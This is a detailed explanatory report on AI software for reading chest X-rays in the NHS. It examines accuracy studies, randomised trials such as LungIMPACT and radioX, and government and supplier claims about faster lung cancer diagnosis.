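Duncan and colleagues measured how well qXR agrees with radiologists about which X-rays are suspicious. Most suspicious X-rays don't lead to a cancer diagnosis, so these results aren't cancer detection rates. The radiologists also couldn't see the patients' histories or earlier X-rays, so they would have marked old, harmless changes and known cancers as urgent.

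| What read the X-rays | What it had to find | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Leeds (self-requested X-rays) | Cancer diagnosed within a year | 75.4% | 90.2% |
| Clinicians, Sheffield | Cancer diagnosed by the specialist team | 66.3% | 98.0% |
| Samsung software, Sheffield | Cancer diagnosed by the specialist team | 60.9% | 83.3% |
| Annalise, Greater Manchester | Cancer whose X-ray a clinician had already reported as abnormal | 95.9% | 79.1% (estimated) |
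| qXR with the supplier's thresholds, Glasgow | X-rays that radiologists found urgently suspicious | 42.9% | 91.6% |
| qXR with the four-finding formula, Glasgow | X-rays that radiologists found urgently suspicious | 83.1% | 81.3% |

Annalise was tested on an easier task than qXR, so the table does not show that Annalise is better.

### What a flag means for a patient

Suppose GPs send 10,000 people for a chest X-ray and 60 of them (0.6%) have lung cancer, the rate Woznitza and colleagues found across five NHS trusts. At the Manchester rates, the software flags about 58 of the 60 people with lung cancer. It also flags about 2,080 (21%) of the 9,940 people without it. A flagged patient therefore has about a 1 in 37 chance of having lung cancer.

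The answer depends heavily on how common the disease is. Bramley and colleagues cite a rate of 1.4% for GP-requested X-rays, from *The incidence of lung cancer amongst primary care chest radiograph referrals* (Bhartia, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024). At that rate, there are 140 cancers in the 10,000 X-rays. The software flags about 134 of them and misses 6, and the number of false flags barely changes, at about 2,060.

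| | 60 cancers in 10,000 | 140 cancers in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 58 | 134 |
| Cancers missed | 2 | 6 |
| False flags | 2,080 | 2,060 |
| Chance that a flag is a cancer | 1 in 37 | 1 in 16 |

A flag from the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is therefore more than twice as likely to be correct in one place as in another.

Both columns overstate the software's accuracy, because they apply a sensitivity measured on visible cancers to all cancers. If 12 of the 60 cancers are invisible on X-ray and the software doesn't flag those patients for some other reason, it catches 46 cancers and misses 14. The chance that an unflagged patient has cancer then rises from about 1 in 3,200 to about 1 in 560.

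A clinician still reads the image after a false flag, so for most of those 2,080 people the only consequence should be an earlier report. False flags could cause harm if clinicians start ordering CT scans because the software flagged something, or if they see so many false flags that they stop taking flags seriously.

### Clinicians with and without AI

In a reader study, clinicians read the same set of X-rays with and without the software, often a few weeks apart.

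In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, AI raised the sensitivity of 24 physicians from 75.7% to 85.6% and their specificity from 84.3% to 87.0%. The rise in both is encouraging, because physicians who simply flagged more X-rays as abnormal would gain sensitivity but lose specificity. However, the physicians were looking for all kinds of chest abnormality, not just signs of cancer.

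The review *Future implications of artificial intelligence in lung cancer screening* describes an experiment by Yoo and colleagues. With AI, junior radiologists' sensitivity rose by 11% and their specificity stayed the same. Senior radiologists' sensitivity didn't rise significantly, but their specificity improved by 7%. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* describes a test of 18 readers looking for collapsed lungs, in which less experienced readers also gained most.

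The benefit to the NHS may therefore depend on who reports the X-rays. In Sheffield, seven consultants who specialise in chest imaging had reported 91% of them, and such specialists probably gain the least from the software. A hospital that relies on trainees or general radiologists might benefit more.

AI can also make clinicians less accurate. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer* cites an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which radiologists raised more false alarms when the AI gave them wrong results. This is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. NICE's committee also worried that clinicians might miss abnormalities because they look less carefully at X-rays they know the software found normal.

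Reader studies are also a little artificial. The clinicians know they are being tested, no patient depends on their answers, and the X-rays often show far more disease than they would see in a normal day's work. NICE found two studies that timed readers, at least partly in laboratory-like conditions, and AI did not make reading faster in either.

Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reports on a multinational study in which AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine X-rays identified 209 undiagnosed cancers, or about one for every 2,400 X-rays. This suggests that the software can find cancers in people not suspected of having the disease. The number of cancers found doesn't establish the software's accuracy, which also depends on how many cancers it missed and how many healthy people it flagged.

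### Does accuracy differ between patients?

Nobody has good evidence of how accurate the tools in the NHS rollout are. In 2023 NICE asked for research on people whose X-rays are hard to take well, such as those with severe obesity or a curved spine. It also asked for research on younger women who don't smoke and people with several illnesses, whose cancers clinicians can find hard to spot.

Among the British studies since then, neither Bramley and colleagues nor Maiter and colleagues published accuracy by age, sex or ethnicity. Sheffield's 92 cancers were too few for such a breakdown. Even for all patients together, the margin of error on the software's sensitivity ran from 50% to 71%, and 79% of the patients were white, so any figure for a smaller ethnic group would have been very unreliable. Manchester's 1,282 cancers should be enough to compare men and women, at least.

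The software is likely to raise more false alarms among 70-year-olds than its overall specificity of 79% implies, because older people have more abnormalities of every kind. The Manchester cancer patients were 71 on average and the GP patients 59 or 60. Bramley and colleagues attributed the higher frequency of signs of ageing in the cancer group, such as thin bones and spinal arthritis, to this age difference.

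The concern about ethnicity rests mostly on indirect evidence. Maiter and colleagues cite research by Gichoya and colleagues showing that AI can identify a patient's race from an X-ray. This suggests that normal X-rays differ between populations, which makes it riskier to rely on training images from elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that any NHS tool is biased.

Evidence about different scanners is even more limited. All the Sheffield X-rays came from three machines of the same Samsung model, running Samsung's software, so the study can't show how well the tool would work on another manufacturer's images.

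The setting clearly affects the results. In the preprint on AI findings, software flagged 43.0% of GP-requested X-rays as abnormal, compared with 63.5% from emergency departments. In Glasgow, the four-finding formula had a specificity of 81% on GP and outpatient X-rays, but 64% on the stored set, which included many inpatients.

### Why accuracy doesn't guarantee an earlier diagnosis

A correct flag helps a patient only if it leads a clinician to open the X-ray sooner or notice something they would have overlooked, and the hospital then has a free CT slot. In a shadow-mode study, clinicians don't see the flags, so they can't act on them.

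The time the software could save also varies widely between patients. If it catches a cancer that the clinician would have missed, the Leeds figures suggest it could save months. If the clinician would have caught the cancer anyway, prioritisation can save only the time the X-ray would have spent in the queue.

Those months might not change the outcome, either. In Leeds, patients with a missed cancer were no more likely than the others to have late-stage disease at diagnosis, and their survival was no worse. Bradley and colleagues caution against concluding that a miss is harmless, since large, advanced tumours are the easiest to see, so clinicians tend to catch them first. Among patients diagnosed more than six weeks after the X-ray, 64% of those with a missed cancer had late-stage disease, compared with 55% of the rest.

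In 2023 NICE found no studies that had measured whether AI shortened the time to a CT scan or a diagnosis. It knew of one trial under way, LungIMPACT, that would measure both. Woznitza and colleagues published this randomised trial in March 2026.

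## Randomised trials of faster reading

LungIMPACT tested whether AI prioritisation gets lung cancer patients diagnosed sooner. At five English NHS trusts, an alert for X-rays that the software classified as abnormal cut the median reporting time by 13 hours, but made no significant difference to how soon patients had a CT scan, a diagnosis or treatment.

### How LungIMPACT worked

Woznitza and colleagues included X-rays that GPs had requested for adults between July 2023 and December 2024, and followed the patients until June 2025. The trusts were in London, Leicester, Nottingham, Birmingham, and Essex and Suffolk. Leicester supplied 54% of the X-rays. The researchers removed 4,405 X-rays because of data problems or failed randomisation, which left 93,326 from 86,945 people.

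The trial randomised days rather than patients. On some days, qXR sent an alert to the reporting queue for every X-ray it judged abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately; on the others, it sent no alerts. This design suits a tool that reorders a queue, because if patients in the same queue had been in different groups, moving one forward could have pushed another back. It also spread busy and short-staffed days across both groups.

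Clinicians could see qXR's marks every day, so only the alert differed. Radiographers could also flag a worrying X-ray on any day, which sometimes led to a same-day CT scan.

The hospitals put up notices explaining how to opt out instead of asking each patient for consent, and one person opted out. The patients were therefore close to the usual mix, and staff had little reason to treat them differently. Qure.ai didn't update the software during the trial, and an independent statistician analysed the results.

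### Faster reports, but not faster diagnoses

| Time from X-ray to | Median, "off" days | Median, "on" days | Ratio of geometric means (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) |
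| CT scan, if the X-ray was coded for CT referral | 7 days | 6 days | 1.02 (0.81–1.28) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

The last column uses geometric means because a few patients wait a very long time and would dominate an ordinary average. To get a geometric mean, a statistician averages the logarithms of the waits and converts the result back into days. For waits of 10, 20 and 400 days, the ordinary average is 143 days and the geometric mean is 43.

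The ratio is the geometric mean for "on" days divided by that for "off" days. A ratio of 0.98 means the wait was 2% shorter with prioritisation. The confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

Only the interval for reporting time excludes 1. The geometric mean wait for treatment, which takes every patient into account, was the same in both groups. The median wait was 3.5 days longer with prioritisation, but a median depends only on the patients in the middle.

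The interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, which for a 46-day wait means about 8 days sooner to 7 days later. Woznitza and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-day gain, which now looks unlikely. A gain of a few days is still possible, so their statement that the trial "conclusively" showed no impact on time to diagnosis is a little too strong.

The two-day difference in the medians is probably due to chance, because the interim results pointed the other way. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported those interim results, in which the median across 191 cancers was 33.5 days with prioritisation and 30 days without. In the final results, based on 558 cancers, the median was two days shorter with prioritisation.

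The stage of the cancers at diagnosis didn't differ significantly either. There was no significant difference in time to CT or diagnosis at any single trust or in any three-month period.

The alerts greatly shortened reporting times for the fastest reports but made very little difference to the slowest. With prioritisation, staff completed the fastest quarter of reports within 6.6 hours, compared with 15.8 hours without it. The slowest quarter took more than 93 hours with prioritisation and more than 99 without it.

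### Why the wait for a CT scan looks so long

A diagnosis normally requires a CT scan, yet the typical patient waited 53 days for a scan and only 44 or 46 for a diagnosis. This is because the diagnosis figure covers only the 558 patients with lung cancer, while the CT figure covers all 13,347 patients who had a scan at any point after the X-ray, often for an unrelated reason such as a later visit to the emergency department.

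Woznitza and colleagues included all these scans in case prioritisation had unintended harms, such as a normal AI result falsely reassuring a clinician and delaying a scan. But thousands of the scans were irrelevant and could have diluted a real effect. The researchers checked the records by hand and found that the X-ray had never prompted a scan more than 14 days later, so they also analysed the 2,766 scans done within 14 days. The median time to a scan was 8 days in both groups.

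Because of that cut-off, the comparison would miss the improvement if prioritisation brought some scans forward from the third week to the second. The published counts suggest this may have happened. On "on" days, 1,452 of 42,833 patients (3.4%) had a CT scan within 14 days, compared with 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) on "off" days, a difference of about 4 patients in every 1,000.

This difference would be significant on a simple statistical test, but it wasn't one of the trial's planned outcomes, and a proper test would have to allow for the randomisation by day. The alerts may have brought some scans forward or led to extra ones. Either way, patients with cancer did not get a clearly faster diagnosis.

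### Where the weeks go

Woznitza had already led a trial, without AI, in which patients did get a much faster diagnosis. The trial, radioX, randomised half-day sessions at Homerton University Hospital in London to immediate or standard reporting (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*). In the immediate sessions, a radiographer was supposed to report each X-ray before the patient left the department. Anyone whose X-ray looked suspicious for lung cancer could have a CT scan the same day. In the standard sessions, a radiographer reported the X-rays within 24 hours.

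The trial included 8,682 X-rays, and 49 patients had lung cancer. The median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 32 days in the immediate group and 63 days in the standard group.

Patients in the immediate group waited half as long, probably more because they were still in the building and could go straight to the scanner than because their reports were faster. Reports were fast in both groups, with a median of zero hours in the immediate group and one hour in the standard group. An hour can't directly account for a 31-day difference in the wait.

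The delays in LungIMPACT are clearest among the 450 cancer patients whose X-rays were called abnormal by both qXR and the clinician. Their median wait was 8 days for a CT scan and 38 days for a diagnosis, so roughly 30 days came after the scan, while they waited for clinics, biopsies, laboratory results and the team meeting. Prioritisation saved 13 hours, about 1% of the usual wait for a diagnosis. Even an instant report would have saved only about two days unless the later steps also changed.

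If LungIMPACT's hospitals had scanned these patients on the day of the X-ray, they would have saved about 8 days directly, compared with the 31 days saved in radioX. Part of the radioX gain may have come from other changes, such as fewer patients being delayed between the hospital and their GP, and part may have been chance.

The trial was small, with 27 cancers in one group and 22 in the other, all at one hospital. The slowest quarter of patients waited at least 70 days in the immediate group and 78 in the standard group, a much smaller difference than the one between the medians. The researchers also changed the main outcome from time to treatment to time to diagnosis, because they considered diagnosis easier to date.

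However, the median at nearby Newham University Hospital, which didn't report X-rays immediately, was also 63 days, though this was based on only 11 cancers. Same-day scanning probably speeds up diagnosis, but it may not halve the wait everywhere.

In LungIMPACT, which covered 93,326 chest X-rays, only 172 patients had a CT scan on the day of the X-ray, and only 477 had one within the 72 hours that the National Optimal Lung Cancer Pathway allows. Most people who have a chest X-ray don't need a CT scan, but even among the scans done within 14 days, only 17% met the 72-hour limit. Prioritisation made little difference, with 241 scans inside the limit on days when it was on and 236 on days when it was off.

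Woznitza said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London trust that led the trial, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." The researchers want hospitals to redesign the pathway so that a flag on a suspicious X-ray triggers a CT booking, a clinical review and a specialist referral before the patient goes home. David Baldwin, the trial's chief investigator and a professor of medicine at the University of Nottingham, said the pathway was not ready for the technology.

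This redesign might work, but radioX suggests much of the benefit could come without AI. The software would be most useful where there aren't enough radiographers to report every X-ray on the spot, because it could pick out the patients who should wait while their X-rays are read. LungIMPACT didn't test that because the hospitals kept their usual arrangements for booking scans.

### When the software and the clinician disagreed

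LungIMPACT also produced one of the largest collections of disagreements between AI and clinicians. They disagreed on at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). This count covers all 29 of qXR's findings, most of which have little to do with cancer. For example, it includes X-rays where the software marked an enlarged heart and the clinician's report didn't mention one.

Experienced chest radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these X-rays. They skipped the other 1,756 because they had capped the number of reviews for common, less serious findings. They saw nothing that needed action on 21,511 (81%) of the X-rays they reviewed.

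The paper's abstract gives 6,750 cases with "actionable findings", which appears to be a mistake. That figure is all 28,261 discordant X-rays minus the 21,511, so it includes the 1,756 that nobody reviewed. The actionable categories in the paper's table add up to 4,994.

| Reviewers' recommendation | X-rays | Lung cancers diagnosed later |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 21,511 | 57 |
| CT scan and cancer team, for suspected lung cancer | 672 | 232 |
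| CT scan for a nodule | 559 | 52 |
| Referral for another suspected cancer | 52 | 5 |
| Review by a lung specialist | 488 | 11 |
| Other hospital care | 146 | 0 |
| Follow-up by the GP | 3,077 | 21 |

The reviewers recommended a CT scan for 1,231 patients with suspected lung cancer or a nodule, but clinicians had not necessarily missed anything in these cases. A report that correctly described a tumour could still count as discordant because qXR had also marked the heart. These two groups included 284 cancers, but only 86 cancers in the whole trial had a normal report, so clinicians must already have reported something abnormal for most of the 284.

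Woznitza and colleagues also calculated sensitivity and specificity for each finding. These were 79% and 78% for nodules, and 85% and 40% for opacities. The figures cover only the X-rays on which the software and the clinician disagreed, and exclude the 65,065 on which they agreed. They also measure agreement with a reviewer, not the detection of cancer. For both reasons, they are not comparable with the results from Sheffield or Greater Manchester.

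The cancers themselves are more informative.

| Clinician's report | qXR's result | Lung cancers | Median days to CT | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 8 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 15 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 46 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 72 | 177 |

The 53 patients in the third row are the strongest evidence that AI could do more. The software flagged something but the report was normal, and the typical patient waited 106 days for a diagnosis. If the flags had led to prompt scans, some of these patients might have learned of their cancer about two months sooner.

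However, the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. An "abnormal" result could mean any of qXR's findings, so the software may have flagged something other than the tumour. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the clinician had definitely made an error.

The clinicians could also see qXR's marks when they wrote these reports, so the software was already acting as a second reader for these 53 patients. The clinicians either dismissed what it had marked or judged it unimportant.

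Requiring a CT scan after every dismissed flag would be expensive. On 11,284 of the discordant X-rays, qXR marked an opacity and the reviewer saw none. Lung cancer was later diagnosed in 107 of these cases (0.9%), not much above the 0.6% for all X-rays in the trial. The rate was higher for nodules, which qXR marked on 5,783 X-rays where the reviewer saw none. Of these, 150 (2.6%) were followed by a lung cancer diagnosis. Some of those patients would have had another abnormality that the report did describe, so the nodule flag was not always the only warning sign. Still, a dismissed nodule flag may justify a second look in a patient who is already at high risk. Woznitza and colleagues suggest studying that combination of AI findings and personal risk.

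In the 22 cancer cases in the second row, qXR classified the X-ray as normal and a clinician disagreed. If qXR had reported its normal results autonomously, without a clinician, those 22 patients would have received an all-clear.

### What the result means for the national rollout

Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals introducing chest X-ray AI for GP patients should not use it to prioritise scans. They published that advice 11 weeks before the UK government promised the tools to every trust in England.

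The trial supports the government's claim that AI can speed up the analysis of X-rays, although the gain was 13 hours rather than four days. It doesn't support the claim that this gives patients a faster cancer diagnosis. Faster reports could give the much larger number of people without cancer a slightly earlier all-clear.

The trial also gives little reason to expect more patients to start treatment within 62 days of referral. Treatment didn't start sooner, and the median urgent referral came about two weeks after the X-ray. By then the report was usually finished, so faster reporting had no direct effect on the official waiting time.

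In LungIMPACT, the median reporting time without prioritisation was 47 hours, close to the national median of 2 days for GP-requested X-rays in April 2025, so the trial is a reasonable guide to a typical trust. At a trust with a serious backlog, where X-rays wait two weeks for a report, moving the suspicious ones forward could save much more than 13 hours.

A more accurate product probably wouldn't have changed the result much. qXR flagged the X-ray as abnormal for 503 of the 558 cancer patients, so most were already eligible for the faster queue on days when it was in use. Another product could have helped only by flagging some of the remaining 55 or by raising fewer alerts, and neither would have shortened the wait for a biopsy.

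The bigger gap is that LungIMPACT doesn't compare X-ray reading with and without AI, so it can't show whether the AI's marks helped clinicians. Woznitza and colleagues chose this design because they thought a comparison with no AI would require patients' consent. Asking for consent would have been impractical and might have led staff to examine the X-rays more carefully than usual.

They doubt that a comparison with no AI would have shown a meaningful difference in speed. They think the software's marks would change few decisions to request a CT scan unless the software were highly accurate. They say that measuring time to CT as well as time to diagnosis makes them more confident of this.

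The first reason is plausible, since clinicians rejected so many of qXR's findings. The second is weaker, because time to CT was the same in two groups that both had the marks. Comparing them doesn't show what the time to CT would be without the marks.

Unlike prioritisation, a second reader would save a lot of time for a few patients, which might barely change the median. If clinicians had acted on qXR's flag in all 53 cases, and those patients had been diagnosed as quickly as the 450 whose X-rays both clinicians and qXR had classed as abnormal, the geometric mean for all 558 patients would have fallen by only 7% or 8%. Even a trial as large as LungIMPACT, with a margin of error of about 16% in either direction, would probably not have detected that.

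### Trials of AI as a second reader

Researchers in South Korea have run randomised trials of AI as a second reader, with mixed results.

*AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population* (Nam, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) reports the most encouraging trial. The researchers randomised 10,476 people having health checks at one centre. Experienced radiologists read half of the X-rays with AI and half without. The researchers then counted "actionable" nodules, meaning those that were large enough to need follow-up and were confirmed by a CT scan within three months.

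With AI, the radiologists found actionable nodules in 31 of 5,238 people, compared with 13 of 5,238 without it. They detected cancerous nodules in eight people in the AI group and none in the other group. Each group had 56 false referrals, so the extra detections did not lead to more unnecessary scans.

This is good evidence that AI can help radiologists notice more nodules in everyday work. But eight cancers is a small number, and the radiologists knew when they were using AI. The participants were also quite unlike the NHS patients in LungIMPACT. They had come for a check-up, not because a GP was worried about them, and RSNA's *AI Improves Lung Nodule Detection on Chest X-rays* (2023) reports that only 11% were current or former smokers. The trial measured detection, not how soon people were diagnosed or whether they lived longer.

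A second trial found no benefit. In *Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, Hwang, Goo and colleagues (2023) randomised 3,576 emergency patients with sudden breathing problems or similar symptoms. Trainee radiologists detected 67.2% of acute chest disease with AI and 66.0% without it, and the false-alarm rates were also nearly identical. Less experienced clinicians had gained the most from AI in the reader studies, so the trainees seemed likely to benefit. Acute illness is a different target from a small tumour, but the result suggests that gains in reader studies can disappear in routine care.

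The third trial, *Artificial Intelligence Solution for Chest Radiographs in Respiratory Outpatient Clinics* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2023), tested AI with doctors who weren't radiologists. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Physicians Achieve Higher Diagnostic Accuracy in Interpreting Chest X-Rays*, the doctors found more lung abnormalities and made fewer false referrals with AI, but it didn't affect their clinical decisions. LungIMPACT also found an improvement at one step that didn't carry through to the next.

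Finding more nodules doesn't always mean finding more cancers, either. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) describes a randomised trial of AI for CT scans of people without symptoms. Radiologists using AI found nodules in 52.9% of people, compared with 32.6% for radiologists without it, and recommended more follow-up scans. Doctors diagnosed no lung cancers in either group during the reported follow-up.

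One way to stop clinicians from dismissing useful flags is to have someone else check them. The study of nearly 500,000 routine X-rays that Cipriano reports used this approach at 41 hospitals in Central and Eastern Europe. An external panel also reviewed the X-rays the AI flagged. Clinicians selected 4,288 patients for follow-up, and 209 of them (4.9%) had an undiagnosed cancer. But the study wasn't randomised, so nobody knows how many of the 209 the hospitals would have found anyway. The study's presenter was the chief technology officer of Carebot, a Czech AI company.

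### Glasgow's RADICAL trial

The British trial that comes closest to comparing AI with no AI is RADICAL, in Glasgow, which also produced the qXR flagging study by Duncan and colleagues. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (Steel, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the local health board divided its nine hospitals into three sectors, which started using qXR at two-month intervals. This is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the technology, in a random order. Researchers can compare each sector before and after its start date, and use the sectors still waiting to check for changes that were happening anyway.

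With only three sectors, that check is fairly weak. If one sector hired a radiologist or lost a scanner at the wrong moment, the result could be mistaken for an effect of the software.

Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *radiograph accelerated detection and identification of cancer in the lung*, lists the main outcome as the time from the X-ray to a decision on whether to recommend a CT scan. A good result on this measure wouldn't on its own show that patients are diagnosed sooner, because LungIMPACT found that hospitals can speed up an early step without patients getting a faster diagnosis.

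The University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* reports a total of 87,000 X-rays, 12 months of data collection and 12 months of follow-up. It lists "proven feasibility" as an achievement, meaning that the software worked within the hospitals' systems. It gives no waiting times and lists four papers as still being written. As of early December 2026, the team doesn't seem to have published any results on how quickly patients had a CT scan, a diagnosis or treatment. Staff told Steel and colleagues that scans had become faster, but they were giving their impression rather than a measured result.

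When the results appear, they may be hard to attribute to AI. Futurescot reported that Katriona Brooksbank, the health board's regional head of innovation, told a conference that the hospitals had changed the pathway at the same time. Previously, the hospital would write to the GP about a suspicious X-ray, and arranging the CT scan could take a couple of weeks. During the trial, outpatient staff phoned patients directly once a clinician had confirmed the AI's finding, and some had the scan the same day. The new process is close to what the LungIMPACT researchers recommend. If Glasgow's patients did get faster scans, the phone calls may have helped more than the software.

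## Before-and-after figures from hospitals

Most of the waiting times that other hospitals have published have the same problem as Glasgow's, because the hospitals made several changes at once. Typically, a hospital measures its waits, installs the AI, changes a few other things and measures again. The government's 4-day figure seems to come from comparisons like this.

### Four days instead of eight

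The UK government doesn't appear to have published any data behind its claim that radiologists analyse scans in an average of 4 days, "compared to 8 days for the most complex cases previously". The figures came from 25 trusts, but there is no public record of which trusts they were, how many X-rays they counted, which months they compared or what made a case complex.

As worded, the claim compares the current average reporting time with the previous time for complex cases. Suppose a hospital takes 3 days to report an ordinary X-ray and 8 days to report a complex one, and one X-ray in five is complex. Its average is 4 days, so it could truthfully make the government's claim without having changed anything. Ministers may have meant that the time for complex cases fell from 8 days to 4, which would be a real improvement.

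A 4-day average may be roughly what an ordinary hospital manages without prioritisation. It is longer than the national median of 2 days that Woznitza and colleagues give for GP-requested X-rays in April 2025, but a few very late reports can pull an average far above the median, so the difference doesn't prove that trusts with AI are slower than the rest. LungIMPACT's median without prioritisation was also about 2 days, and waits as spread out as those would typically average 4 or 5 days.

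The 25 trusts may not be typical of the 64 that the AI Diagnostic Fund covers. *Early NHS rollout of chest AI reveals complex slow progress*, a trade summary of the national evaluation, reports that trusts had to supply figures before the software arrived and every six months afterwards, and that many struggled to compile them. If the 25 are the trusts that managed it, they are probably among the better organised, and their waits might have fallen without the software.

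### Four million patients

The "over 4 million" patients with a faster diagnosis or all-clear look like a count of everyone whose X-ray the software processed. In July 2026, Rob Dale, NHS England's lead on AI diagnostics, said that AI was supporting one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026). NHS England puts the total number of chest X-rays at more than 600,000 a month. A third of that is about 200,000 a month, or 4 million in 20 months. Allowing for trusts starting at different times, 4 million is about the number of X-rays the software should have processed by June.

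Knowing whether a patient got a faster result requires estimating how long the result would have taken without the software. LungIMPACT estimated this for its own patients, but nobody seems to have done so for the 4 million. A hospital that uses AI only to reorder its queue also can't give every patient a faster result, because moving some X-rays forward pushes others back.

"Lung cancer" is also a generous description. GPs request only about 2.2 million of England's 7 million chest X-rays a year, according to Woznitza and colleagues. Hospitals request most of the others, often to look for conditions such as pneumonia, and many of those patients were never waiting to hear about cancer.

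Very few of the 4 million people in the government's count can have had a faster cancer diagnosis, and nearly all the rest could at best have had a faster all-clear. At the 0.6% rate found in LungIMPACT, about 24,000 of the 4 million would have lung cancer. The true number could be higher, since hospital patients have more cancer than the GP patients in LungIMPACT.

### Barts Health and two other English trusts

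Barts Health NHS Trust in London has reported some of the largest improvements. After it introduced qXR, the reporting time for its most urgent chest X-rays fell from 13 days to 5, and for urgent cancer cases from 12 days to 7, according to RAD Magazine's *AI partnership helps speed up lung cancer detection across north-east London* (2026). The figures come from the North East London Cancer Alliance, which runs the programme, and its partner Qure.ai, which makes the software. Both have an interest in the programme's success. The article gives no patient numbers or dates, and doesn't make clear whether the figures are means or medians.

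Before it introduced the software, Barts had a 13-day queue for its most urgent X-rays, more than six times the national median wait for GP-requested ones. Prioritisation should help most when queues are long, so the AI may well account for some of the improvement. But a queue that long also gives managers good reason to pay for overtime or bring in extra staff, with or without new software. The improved waits of 5 and 7 days are still well above the national median, and the alliance now aims for less than 3 days for every chest X-ray.

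It is also unclear how Barts chose the X-rays it compared. qXR sorts X-rays into "prioritisation buckets" by severity, but those buckets didn't exist before Barts had the software. Unless somebody ran qXR on the old X-rays, the trust must have identified the most urgent ones another way, and the 13-day and 5-day figures could then describe different kinds of patient.

The alliance has started a two-year evaluation and plans to track the time to CT and to diagnosis, which matter more to patients.

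Storey and colleagues published a comparison from another single trust in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The time from X-ray to CT scan fell from 6 days to 3.6, according to Woznitza and colleagues, who are critical of the study. The trust extensively redesigned its pathway at the same time, which Storey and colleagues acknowledged was a significant limitation. They also counted patients whose CT scan looked suspicious for lung cancer, rather than those with a confirmed diagnosis. Some suspicious findings turn out to be harmless, so the result doesn't establish that people with cancer learned of it sooner.

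Somerset had reported a similar result three years earlier with Red dot, which has since left the UK market. In Digital Health's *AI algorithm helps Somerset clinicians detect lung cancer faster* (2022), the consultant radiologist Paul Burn said the average time from X-ray to CT had fallen from 7 days to 2.8. He attributed the fall to a combination of the AI and other causes.

### What happened in Grampian

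The most detailed before-and-after comparison comes from NHS Grampian, the health board for the Aberdeen area, which began using Annalise in 2022. Two accounts of how it went differ greatly.

Phillips, chief clinical officer of the supplier, Harrison.ai, writes in *From Pilot to National Infrastructure* that the share of patients diagnosed and treated within the 62-day target rose from 52% to 100%. Phillips cites *Realistic Medicine*, the annual report of Scotland's chief medical officer, Smith, which gives the same percentages for a 12-month trial but no patient numbers.

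The other account is an independent evaluation by the Scottish Health Technologies Group (SHTG), which advises Scotland's NHS on new technology. It clearly covers the same project, since Smith names SHTG as a partner. SHTG's *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinician review of chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2025) compares 68 lung cancer patients from the 12 months to April 2024 with 113 from 2019, before the pandemic.

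| Measure | 2019 | With AI and other changes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to treatment | 58 days | 51 days | 0.117 |
| Time within which 95% of patients started treatment | 113 days | 84 days | Not given |
| Share of cancers that were treatable | 41% | 53% | 0.148 |
| Time from X-ray report to CT scan | Not given | 6 days shorter | Below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the result for the faster CT scan meets that threshold, and SHTG calls the results for treatment inconclusive.

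These figures are hard to reconcile with a 100% success rate. If every patient had started treatment within 62 days, it couldn't have taken 84 days for 95% of them to start. Patients in the second group waited a mean of 51 days, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20, which suggests that about a quarter of them waited longer than 62 days.

The two accounts may count time from different points, or Smith's percentages may describe a smaller group. The official standard covers only eligible patients with an urgent referral. Smith may also have used early results. SHTG (2024) published an interim analysis in March 2024 that included only 27 patients who had reached treatment. Until someone publishes the numbers behind the 100%, the SHTG figures are the ones to rely on.

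Phillips also writes that "100% of lung nodules were detected earlier". In SHTG's evaluation, the software flagged only 82% of the patients later diagnosed with lung cancer.

Other versions of the Grampian story have drifted as well. Futurescot reported that patients got treatment 30 days sooner on average. The average gain was 7 days. The 30 days is roughly the difference between 113 and 84, which is about the slowest patients. A Grampian radiologist, Dr Wilkie, described that measure correctly in STV News' *AI technology helping detect lung cancer to be trialled across Scotland*, but also said that the project was finding 12% more treatable cancers. In fact the treatable share of cancers rose by 12 percentage points, possibly by chance, while the number of treatable cancers in the comparison fell from about 45 to 35. (SHTG prints the 2019 number as 65 out of 110, but that would be 59%.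 Only 45 fits both its percentage and its p-value.)

### More than software

Grampian made several other changes when it brought in the AI. It paid for extra X-ray reporting outside normal hours and asked radiologists to report flagged X-rays urgently. Previously, a suspicious report went back to the GP, who saw the patient and then requested a CT scan. After the change, a hospital coordinator requested the scan and told the patient.

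The hospital also reserved 20 CT slots a week for these patients and used fewer than four on average, so it is not surprising that the patients got their scans six days sooner.

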